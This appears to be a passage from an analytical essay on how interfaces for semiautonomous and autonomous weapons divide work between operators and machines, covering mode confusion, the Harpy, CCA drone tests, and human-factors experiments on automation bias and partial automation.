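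One possible explanation is that some people were describing what the equipment could do and others what the army let it do. These differ for another South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out the whole process alone, including questioning and warning the person it had detected. Potential customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM provided three modes. In the first, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and gives the command to fire. In the second, the operator supervises the gun and can override it. The third has no supervision. By 2017, according to the company, every user had chosen the first mode, so an accurate description of what the gun can do could contradict an accurate description of how it is used.

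Recognising the target seems to have been a bigger obstacle than automating the shot. Testa said that engineers could "easily" make existing remote weapon stations aim and engage by themselves, but that the sensors and processors of the time would give little or no assurance about what the weapons hit.

### The Harpy and the homing missile

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition (a weapon that flies around an area looking for a target) that attacks enemy radars. The crew choose the area and launch the Harpy without a particular radar in mind. When it detects a radar that meets its criteria, it dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack. Scharre and Horowitz class the Harpy as one of the few weapons in service that leave people out of the loop.

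The American HARM missile also destroys radars, but its crew must fire it at a specific one. Scharre and Horowitz explain the difference by how long each weapon can fly. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air searching for a radar for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so its flight lasts about four and a half minutes. If fired without a known target, it would probably run out of fuel before it found one.

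A loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. Some critics therefore argue that a homing missile also selects its own target, since its seeker picks something out of its field of view. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate is needless. Their reply shows that the definition is inconvenient, not that it is wrong. A better argument is that the crew launching a HARM homing missile know which radar they are attacking, while the crew launching a Harpy loitering munition do not.

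Still, that distinction depends partly on how long a weapon can search, which is a matter of degree. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile falls in between. Its crew can assess the risk to civilians and friendly forces in an area, then assign the missile to find armoured vehicles there. It reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Someone can also guide it to a chosen target with a laser. The first use resembles the Harpy's and the second is ordinary semiautonomous attack, so the missile's classification depends on how the crew use it.

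### Reloading and stoppages

Reloading determines how long a remote weapon can stay useful and when somebody has to go near it. It gets little attention in debates about autonomous weapons, probably because it raises few moral questions.

CROWS uses machine guns and grenade launchers designed for soldiers to operate by hand. The gunner can aim and fire from inside the vehicle, but someone has to be at the mount to load the gun or clear a jam. On an armoured vehicle, that can mean leaving cover during a fight. An unmanned vehicle has nobody on board to do it, so the Droid has to return to its crew.

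The US Army developed a prototype called ARAS to remove this limitation. Its gun was designed for remote use, and the mount carried more ammunition. The operator could load and clear the gun remotely, and the system could reload or change the type of ammunition in about six seconds. The Soviet T-72 tank has had a mechanical loader since the 1970s, but it also has a crew inside who can deal with the loader when it breaks down.

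A soldier beside a machine gun can see the ammunition belt running out and hear a jam, but a remote operator knows only what the interface provides. The interface has to show how many rounds are left, since a gun can use a hundred in ten seconds. With a system like ARAS, which can switch between lethal and non-lethal ammunition, it also has to show which type is in the gun. An operator who is wrong about that could kill someone they meant to drive away, or fail to stop an attacker.

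The operator also needs to know why a gun has stopped. It may be empty or jammed, a safety setting may be blocking it, or the command may never have arrived. All four look the same on the video screen, but the operator should withdraw an empty gun, try to clear a jammed one, check the setting on a blocked one, and restore communications if the link has failed. Repeatedly pressing the trigger is dangerous if commands are merely late, because the gun may fire after the target has moved or somebody has approached it.

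A mechanical loader reduces the need to send people to the gun, but it also removes the pause when a hand-loaded gun runs out of ammunition. During that pause, the crew can inspect the gun, and a malfunctioning gun can do no more damage until they reload it. Designers who automate reloading may want to replace the pause with a deliberate check.

### A wingman that takes orders

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters. The two designs are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. Both were still in testing in late 2026, although the air force had already ordered production versions. The air force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

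In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury drone in flight for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level orders, and software on the drone interpreted them and carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The air force did not disclose what those tasks were, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

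Earlier tests with another drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, show more clearly what such orders are like. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes an F-22 pilot using a tablet to command one in October 2025. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports a later test in which the pilot told the drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated attacks. These orders vary widely in scope. A new waypoint sets where the aircraft goes, while an order to patrol leaves it to work out much of the flying. The pilot has to know how much each order delegates while also flying a fighter.

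Attacks follow a similar division. The Fury fired its first missile in July 2026, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. According to an Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the company's software took in a target track (a record of an object's position and movement), an operator told the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired. Like the pilot launching a missile beyond visual range, the operator depends on information from a machine to make the choice.

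The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It also quotes a general who said the tests showed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the operator chooses the target and the aircraft performs the steps that follow. They would be much harder to reconcile if the parameters were an area and a type of enemy aircraft, because the drone would then be selecting targets much as a Harpy does. The announcement does not define the parameters, so it is unclear whether the operator or the aircraft selects the target.

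The Vengeance fired its first missile in November. According to the air force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), earlier flights were used to check that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. Precise execution is necessary, but it doesn't help an operator who has misunderstood what a command will do.

The air force has begun to involve the people who would use the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the Fury prototypes, but it gives no figures for their workload or mistakes. In late September, Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reported that the service was still choosing a supplier for the software that will run the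 missions. Until it chooses one, the software may change, and operators can't be sure that what they learn about the aircraft's behaviour will remain true.

### Which tasks stay with people?

The table shows who performs each task in normal use. "Switchable" means that the crew can select a mode in which either a person or the machine performs the task. For missiles and the Harpy, positioning includes the final steering towards the target. Firing means starting an attack on a particular target, which for the Harpy happens long after launch.

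| Weapon | Navigation | Positioning | Target selection | Firing | Reloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk Block IV | Shared: people set the route, missile flies it | Machine | Person | Person | None; single use |
| Air-to-air homing missile | Person, in the launching aircraft | Shared | Person, with computer identification | Person | None; single use |
| Harpy | Shared: people set the area, machine searches it | Machine | Machine | Machine | None; single use |
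| CROWS | Person | Shared | Person | Person | Person |
| Phalanx | Person, steering the ship | Machine | Switchable | Switchable | Person |
| SGR-A1 | None; fixed post | Shared | Person; switchable in some accounts | Person; switchable in some accounts | Person, presumably |
| Super aEgis II | None at a fixed post | Shared | Switchable | Switchable | Person, presumably |
| CCA | Shared: pilot gives orders, software flies | Shared | Person | Shared: operator orders, aircraft carries out | Person, on the ground |

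Machines do at least some of the positioning in every row, while people still reload all the weapons that can be reloaded. Target selection varies the most. Lack of time explains some of this variation, since a navy can hardly ask an operator to approve each shot at a missile seconds from the ship. It does not explain why the Harpy selects its own targets, because the Harpy has hours. A simple test can pick out the targets of both the Harpy and the Phalanx: a radar gives off a recognisable signal, and an incoming missile is fast and on course to hit the ship. A sentry gun detects people by heat and movement, which do not show who is a soldier, and its users have mostly kept the decision for themselves.

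The switchable entries are all in target selection and firing. Drone operators can also switch navigation between themselves and the aircraft, but confusion about who is steering usually endangers only the aircraft. An operator who mistakes the mode of a Phalanx or a Super aEgis II will be wrong about whether the gun needs permission to fire.

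## Why is shared work harder to design an interface for?

Shared work is arguably harder to design an interface for because the operator still has tasks to do and can mistake which mode the weapon is in. Many semiautonomous weapons have this problem. An unsupervised autonomous weapon with a single fixed setting does not, because it has only one mode and leaves the operator nothing to do. When work is shared, the interface has to show whether the operator or the machine is doing each task, and let tasks pass between them in both directions. It has to keep an operator who has had little to do ready to take over. It also has to present the machine's judgements in a form the operator can check, all within the time the engagement allows.

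### Who is doing what?

In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau study machines that a person and software control together. They describe mode confusion as a mismatch between what the machine does and the user's mental model of its behavior. The user may be wrong about which mode the machine is in, or may know the mode but misunderstand what the machine does in it.

Suppose an air-defence gun waits for the operator's approval in one mode and fires unless the operator objects in the other. The operator sees an aircraft approaching, isn't sure whose it is, and waits for a better look. The gun then holds its fire in the first mode but may destroy the aircraft in the second. A colleague may have changed the mode an hour earlier.

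Airliners have had a similar problem. In one type, pilots used the same display window to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is a descent of about 620 feet a minute, a quarter of the 2,500. The window worked correctly in both modes, but a pilot who mistook the mode could enter a sensible number and get a dangerous descent.

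The risk of mode confusion grows when software can change modes by itself, because the operator has to notice changes that nobody in the crew made. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) argue in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* that confusion becomes more likely as systems become more complex, so the problem extends beyond early cockpits.

A light that shows the name of the mode may not give the operator enough information. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US defence secretary, pointed out in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and that the work can be divided differently for each. A vehicle might be driving itself while the operator aims the gun. The label "semi-automatic" would be accurate, but it would not show whether the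 operator or the machine was steering.

### Passing a task across

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air-defence command, uses Sheridan's distinction between sharing control and trading it. A person and a computer share control when they control different things at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. The operator of an armed ground vehicle shares control by driving while software keeps the gun on a target, and trades control if the radio link fails and the vehicle drives itself home. Sharing control requires the designer to decide who does which task, and trading it also requires deciding when the machine should take over and when the operator should take the task back.

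When operators give a task to the machine, they need to know that it has accepted the task and is working on the right object. They need more information to take a task back, because they have to find out what the machine was doing, what it was about to do and why it stopped, possibly while a gun is still moving.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. For example, if a damaged track pulls a vehicle to the left, its steering software might compensate so well that the operator sees it drive straight. By the time the software can no longer compensate, the vehicle is already in trouble and the operator has had no warning. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

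A task can also go undone because the design doesn't make clear whether the operator or the machine is responsible for it. Bainbridge cites Enstrom and Rouse, who argued that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

Designers also cannot assume that operators will hand over work when they are busiest. Sinaiko, whom Bainbridge quotes, observed in 1972 that people were willing to let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

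### Counting the cases

If each of the five tasks is assigned to either the person or the machine, there are 32 possible allocations. Any one of the five tasks can be handed over in each allocation, so there are 32 × 5 = 160 possible one-task handovers, half from person to machine and half from machine to person. If tasks can also be shared, there are 243 allocations and 2,430 possible changes to a single task. An autonomous weapon that always does all five tasks itself has one allocation and no handovers.

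These numbers are a better guide to the difficulty of testing and training than to the difficulty of designing the display. Five indicators, one for each task, can show all 32 allocations. But an operator may easily take over the aiming while the vehicle is parked and fail to do so while also driving, so testers cannot assume that a handover that works in one allocation will work in another.

Real designs avoid most of these cases by offering only a few modes. The Super aEgis II sentry gun has three, which gives six possible switches from one mode to another. Operators can learn six switches, but they cannot use the combinations that the designer left out. Suppose the tracked vehicle in the earlier example has only a manual mode and an assisted mode, in which software both drives and aims. An operator in fog may want help with aiming but not trust the software to drive, and neither mode allows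 that.

Having few modes also means that each mode change transfers several tasks at once. If the operator of this vehicle leaves assisted mode because the software is about to drive into a ditch, the operator has to take over aiming as well as steering, even though the software may have been aiming well. Having fewer modes makes mode confusion less likely, but it gives the operator more to do at a bad moment.

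The comparison with full autonomy is also a little unfair, because it compares flexible sharing with fixed autonomy. A semiautonomous weapon can have a fixed division too. The operator of a simple homing missile chooses the target and launches, the missile steers itself, and neither can take over the other's work. An autonomous gun, meanwhile, has two possible divisions if its crew can switch it to manual control. So the number of cases grows because the division can change, which designers of semiautonomous weapons often want but do not always need. Some handovers can still happen when the division is fixed. If tracking software fails on a gun that the operator can still point, the operator has to take over the aiming whether or not the designer planned for it.

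### The operator who is left over

Most of Bainbridge's paper concerns people who look after highly automated factories and aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. The operator's main job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

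Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Operators therefore need an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Factories tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, and found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also miss a failure of the Droid's motion alert, because the alert is silent both when it is broken and when the road is empty.

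Taking over is difficult because automation deprives operators of the practice they need to do it. Manual skills deteriorate, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators are also slow to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they lack the running picture of events they would build up in direct control. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time for this, and conditions are probably unusual because something has just gone wrong.

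Hawley and colleagues add that the leftover tasks may not make sense together. If operators cannot see the logic behind their set of tasks, they struggle to form a mental model of the whole process, and without one they are unlikely to intervene well. Hawley and colleagues consider this a subtler problem than having too much or too little work. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) rejects the beliefs that automation reduces the need for people and for training, because monitoring the automation gives operators extra work.

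All this needs some adjustment before it applies to semiautonomous weapons. A factory or an aircraft in flight may need somebody to stabilise it immediately, whereas a gun covering a road can often hold its fire. Holding fire is simple, though dangerous for the troops relying on the gun. A gun defending a ship against missiles has no comparably safe fallback.

Bainbridge's argument is a stronger objection to supervised autonomy than to many semiautonomous arrangements. The operator she describes mostly watches, as does the supervisor of a gun that selects and attacks its own targets. The operator of a semiautonomous weapon has to choose each target, and Bainbridge expected people who dealt with frequent alarms to stay experienced. That operator might therefore stay in practice if the weapon is used often, but probably won't if it fires once a month.

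### Judgements that somebody can check

A designer usually automates a judgement because the machine can make it faster or from more data than a person can. Bainbridge argued that checking such judgements is "an impossible task" for the operator, who cannot confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly and can only consider whether the result seems acceptable. And if the designer automated the judgement because people were not good enough at it, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's opinion.

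If the operator has to follow the details, the one solution she saw was for the computer to make its decisions by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even when a different method would be technically more efficient. An unsupervised autonomous weapon does not have this constraint while in use. Its software can weigh a thousand measurements in a way nobody could follow, as long as the results are good and investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

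Suppose the screen of a semiautonomous weapon labels an object "hostile, 87%". The operator can obey or ignore the label, but cannot check it without the evidence, such as the object's path, its speed, and whether it replied to a signal asking it to identify itself. It also helps to know what the software could not detect. But an operator who reviews all of this has repeated the whole judgement. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

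The screen has to show enough evidence to make automation bias less likely, but not so much that the machine saves the operator no time. Machine learning makes this balance harder to find. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) warns that users often cannot know how such software reaches its output. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, supports pursuing screens that explain part of the software's reasoning. But it cautions that these screens add complexity, which can weaken the operator's control.

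### Thirty seconds

In a hypothetical example, a radar first detects an object 15 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second, and the defenders must fire before it comes within 6 kilometres. That gives them 30 seconds. If the machine takes 10 seconds to track and classify the object, the operator has 20 seconds left. If three objects arrive together, and the machine processes them all at once but the operator must take them one by one, the operator has less than seven seconds for each.

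| Closing speed | Total time | Operator's time, one object | Operator's time per object, three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 30 s | 20 s | 6.7 s |
| 450 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| 600 m/s | 15 s | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| 900 m/s | 10 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The machine takes ten seconds whatever the object's speed, so a faster object reduces only the operator's time. When the speed doubles from 300 to 600 metres a second, the total time falls by half but the operator's share falls by three-quarters. At 900 metres a second, the operator has no time at all.

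The operator has just under seven seconds to notice the alert, find the object, look at the evidence, decide, and give the order. Spending two seconds checking the mode would use nearly a third of that time. The plant operators who came in early to get a feel for the process allowed at least 15 minutes for it, 30 times as long as this entire engagement.

An autonomous gun in the same situation needs ten seconds for processing, which leaves 20 to spare at the lowest speed. Adding a supervisor with a veto brings back much of the problem, because the supervisor must understand the same evidence in the same 20 seconds. The main difference is that a supervised autonomous gun fires when time runs out, while a semiautonomous gun does not.

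Operators sometimes have more time. If a camera first shows a vehicle two kilometres away, approaching at 50 kilometres an hour, the operator has almost two and a half minutes before it arrives. Shared work is hardest to support when an operator who has been idle for hours suddenly has only seconds to act. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge did not think any display would help. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it.

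### The work that full autonomy leaves behind

The comparison so far has favoured full autonomy partly because it covers only the engagement itself. People still have to set an autonomous weapon's limits before activating it and review what it did afterwards. If the weapon allows it, they also supervise the attack and may abort it. Puscas describes three kinds of control that appear in international discussions: control over the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target; control over the environment in which people use it; and control through interaction with the weapon during use. Only the third resembles operating a semiautonomous weapon, but the other two also need an interface.

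Setting limits for a weapon can be harder than choosing its target. The crew of a HARM, a semiautonomous missile, have the simpler task of judging one radar they have already detected. The crew of a Harpy, which is autonomous, have to consider every radar that might switch on within a large area over several hours. A good planning interface for the Harpy would have to show them which radars might be there, how certain that information is, and what might move into the area later.

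Supervision is demanding too. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs situation awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical control. Even with all three, the ICRC says, supervision is "not a panacea", partly because supervisors are also prone to automation bias.

The designer of an autonomous weapon must also foresee situations that an operator would otherwise have handled. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, part of a NATO study of uncrewed vehicles, call software brittle when its designers fixed its rules in advance and it cannot handle circumstances they did not expect. Software that learns from examples is less rigid, but the ICRC argues that machine learning also makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. If a semiautonomous gun's camera shows an ambulance stopping next to a tank,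 the designer can leave the decision to the operator, provided the ambulance is visible on the screen. For an autonomous gun, someone must decide in advance what it will do. This work falls mainly on the people who write and test the software, so it makes the weapon harder to design, but not necessarily its interface.

Puscas contradicts the claim more directly, writing that interfaces become *more* complex as weapons become more autonomous, and that operators need more training. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, reach a similar view by separating two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can manage without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. People trust a machine too much if they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and underuse it if they give it less. But even when its freedom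 matches its abilities, people working with a machine that has a lot of both may not know what it is doing or what it will do next.

Both arguments are about machines that people still have to watch, direct or work with. They suggest that the interface gets harder to design as the machine becomes more capable, as long as a person has a role during use. They give no reason to think that a semiautonomous weapon needs a harder interface than a supervised autonomous one. The interface becomes simpler, at least during the engagement, only when the person's role ends at activation.

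### Does full autonomy exist?

Some experts would reject the comparison between semiautonomous and fully autonomous weapons because they think the latter do not exist. The Defense Science Board wrote that "there exist no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, and that people supervise every machine to some degree. Draper and colleagues had already written that "there are no truly uninhabited systems", because operators will always be in the loop in some way. Puscas made much the same point in 2022.

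Work by Bradshaw and colleagues suggests this will continue, because automating part of a job creates new ways for people and machines to depend on each other. In the most challenging uses of autonomous machines up to 2013, including military drones and Mars rovers, human experts had crucial roles. This was partly because the machines were limited, and partly because the missions involved, or should have involved, joint work. Better machines would remove only the first reason.

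The objection depends on a broad meaning of autonomy. A soldier is not fully autonomous in the Defense Science Board's sense because the soldier has orders and a commander. Neither is a Harpy, since a crew chose where to send it. But the Pentagon's definition covers only what happens after activation, and the Harpy meets it. The board was writing for commanders whose fear of uncontrolled machines was, in its view, holding back useful technology, so it had good reason to stress that people are always involved somewhere, though it did not claim that they are involved at every stage.

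The objection therefore shows that even a fully autonomous weapon needs an interface. There is still fairly good evidence that, during an engagement, an interface must support more tasks when a person and a machine are both working than when the machine works alone. This is not true of every weapon in the two categories. A simple homing missile can be easier to design an interface for than an autonomous weapon that searches a crowded area, and a supervised autonomous gun has most of the problems of a semiautonomous one.

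It is also hard to tell how much of the trouble with existing interfaces comes from shared work itself. The Defense Science Board complained that developers concentrated on the machine and neglected the displays and tools that would let operators confirm that it was carrying out their priorities. If developers have put less effort into interfaces than into everything else, the interfaces would likely be bad even if shared work were easy to design for.

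### Harder, less safe and less effective

An interface is hard to design if the designer has to get many things right before the operator can do their part. This difficulty is distinct from how often the weapon harms the wrong people or does what its users want.

The difficulty of designing a weapon's interface is separate from the weapon's safety. A gun that fired at anything warm inside a fence would need little more than an on switch, so its interface would be easy to design, but the gun would be very unsafe. A semiautonomous gun with a screen so confusing that its operator never dares to shoot is safe for passers-by but useless to the troops behind it. Hawley's later warning about a "dangerous middle ground" in automation concerned safety, and it could be correct even if the interfaces in that middle ground were easy to design.

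Militaries sometimes have good reason to divide work between operator and machine, even though the interface is harder to design. Hawley and colleagues cite the view of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that designers should consider the need for people to take an active part, even if full automation would in theory perform better. An air-defence crew that approves each shot may let through a missile that an automatic gun would have hit. But if the interface lets the crew recognise a friendly aircraft in seven seconds, they may also spare one that the gun would have shot down.

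## What do experiments find when automation is partial?

Experiments do not show that operators always perform worst when automation is partial. In one simulated attack mission, pilots responded faster to cockpit warnings but steered less accurately when they controlled weapon release than when the computer fired by itself. Other experiments have found that people follow wrong recommendations, and that more automation can make it harder for them to take over when the automation fails.

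These results concern performance, which is only an indirect sign of how hard an interface is to design. Performance also depends on how well the display is designed, so a difficult division of tasks could still work well and an easy one could work badly.

### Leaving the trigger to the pilot

In the experiment closest to the question, the psychologist Peter Hancock put 12 pilots in a single-seat flight simulator (*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, 2013). Their flying experience ranged from just under 100 hours to 5,500 and averaged 1,183.

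The pilots had to steer along a path shown on the screen (tracking), reset lights and gauges that left their normal state (monitoring), and search the ground for targets (targeting), all at the same time. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

Hancock automated only the targeting. In the manual condition, the pilot found the target, identified its shape, chose the weapon and released it. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot checked the choice before firing. Under full automation, the computer also fired. The pilots still had to watch the computer, because Hancock told them he would ask how many targets it had correctly destroyed. In both automated conditions, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

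Every pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and one six-minute trial with each kind of automation. On average, a target appeared once a minute and a light or gauge needed attention twice a minute.

Tracking was most accurate under full automation, less accurate under partial automation and least accurate in the manual trials. (The article prints an average error of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, which contradicts its text, so the two numbers are probably swapped.) But when monitoring, pilots responded faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds) than under full automation (3.81 seconds), and response times in the manual trials did not differ significantly from either. The differences between partial and full automation in both tracking and monitoring only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance.

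The targeting results show little about which arrangement is best for hitting the right targets, because the pilots made so few mistakes that there was hardly any room for improvement, and under full automation they did no targeting that Hancock could measure. The pilots' ratings of their own workload did not differ between conditions, although he had expected full automation to feel more stressful because pilots would be responsible for shots they did not control.

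Partial automation came second in tracking and beat full automation in monitoring, so it was not the worst arrangement for either task. Hancock's explanation is that under partial automation nothing could fire without the pilot's consent, so it was safe to look away from the centre of the screen and check the gauges. Under full automation the computer might fire at any moment, so the pilot had to keep watching the area where targets appeared. Making the final decision was an extra task for the pilots, but they could choose when to attend to it.

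However, pilots under "full automation" in this experiment still had to watch the targeting. This was closer to supervised autonomy, except that pilots counted the computer's successes instead of stopping its mistakes. If they could have ignored the targeting, they might have responded to the gauges faster than in any condition tested. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that partial automation is harder for operators than full automation they have to watch, but it does not compare partial automation with a weapon that needs no watching.

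Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His results give this some support, but he acknowledges that it is hard to say how much tracking error a faster response to a gauge is worth. A pilot flying close to the ground might prefer better tracking.

### Taking over after a failure

Hancock's pilots only had to notice that the computer had made a mistake, but taking over the work is harder. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested this by automating a navigation task with advisory software and then making the software fail. Of the automated arrangements, those with intermediate levels of automation best preserved people's situation awareness and their performance once they had to work by hand again.

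Other experiments gave different answers, and most were too small to be conclusive alone. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the arrangements in each experiment from less to more automated. An arrangement counted as more automated if the machine had more authority at the same stage of the work, or if it took over a later stage, such as deciding as well as analysing. They then measured how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results, using a correlation from −1 to 1.

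Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worsened situation awareness (−0.29) and performance after a complete breakdown (−0.34). They compare this trade-off to felling trees, since taller trees fall farther. Workload seemed to fall with more automation, but that result just missed statistical significance.

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. For a weapon, this is roughly the difference between software that marks the people in a picture and software that recommends which of them to attack. If the finding applies to weapons, the step that most endangers the operator's ability to take over comes well before a semiautonomous weapon becomes autonomous.

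A made-up example shows why the choice is difficult even if the pattern is real. Suppose that more automation raises the share of correct decisions from 90% to 96% when the automation works, but lowers it from 80% to 50% when the automation fails. The more automated arrangement is better on average as long as the automation fails in fewer than one case in six. But this average counts all mistakes equally, and mistakes made during a failure may be worse, such as one that kills a friendly crew.

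### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

The main challenge to the meta-analysis is that only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. One tested military personnel on work outside their speciality, one tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

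These four experiments show no consistent effect of the degree of automation on performance. With more automation, routine performance improved among the airline pilots, got worse in one of the military studies and did not change in the other two experiments. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after people had to return to manual work, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

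Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. Automating more of the procedures did not change their routine performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the meta-analysis's pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little reason to apply it to complex work.

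This is a good reason to be cautious, but it does not show that professionals recover well from failures. The nuclear results do not include performance after an automation failure, and the air traffic controller results come from a single study, so there is little evidence about trained people either way. Hancock's results give the challenge some support, because his pilots showed fewer effects than undergraduates had in earlier research. He suggests that some of the field's beliefs may come from testing people without professional experience.

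Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), part of the same exchange of articles. He was replying to Kaber, whose article had started it, and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could deal with some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. This supports using the model in design, but Jamieson and Skraaning's objection is mainly about the people and tasks behind the data.

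Researchers still rely on the pattern despite the disagreement. In a conference paper, Johnson (2025) describes the trade-offs as clear and cites the meta-analysis.

Research on cars has not produced a simple answer either. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road, while drivers of highly automated cars can turn to other tasks. If drivers in either kind of car do so, their situation awareness is worse than in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. In some studies drivers' workload was unsuitable, while in others it was about the same as in manual driving.

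### Following the computer's choice of missile

Automation can also mislead an operator without breaking down, by giving a plausible but wrong recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain tested this in the early 2000s in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, using the task of choosing which in-flight Tomahawk missile to redirect to a new target.

Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and a paper table of missiles and targets. The table showed which missiles could reach a new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. Every student did the task twice, once with the plain table and once with symbols that ranked three candidate missiles. The researchers called these levels 1 and 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although level 2 provides only a list of options, without ranking them.

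For half of the students, the computer's ranking was wrong. They had intelligence that its formula could not take into account, and that intelligence made another missile the better choice.

The students decided significantly faster with the rankings, whether or not the rankings were correct, but they were no more accurate overall. They gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), though the article shows the number of errors only in a bar chart. Since the students had the information they needed to reject the bad advice, this looks like automation bias. The automation was mild by the standards of modern weapons, consisting of a few circles on a sheet of paper.

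Cummings and Guerlain responded by dividing the work more finely in their next prototype. The computer calculated which missiles could reach the target, a laborious task with a definite answer, and showed the operator the results without recommending which missile to send. This design fits the meta-analysis's finding about the step from analysis to choice. It also fits a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, on how pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with computer advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

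Performance depends on the number of missiles an operator controls as well as the quality of the advice. In a related experiment described by Cummings and colleagues, operators' performance and situation awareness were significantly lower with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both fast and slow paces.

### Four armed drones and one operator

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared a wider range of automation. Each operator supervised four simulated armed drones, which flew by themselves along planned routes to assigned targets. The operator had to keep them on schedule, respond to changes in the plan and answer messages from commanders. The four versions gave different kinds of help:

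- **Level 1:** the computer put the schedule in a table, and the operator armed and fired the weapons.
- **Level 2:** the computer showed the schedule as a coloured timeline.
- **Level 4:** it also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended delaying particular attacks to spread out the work.
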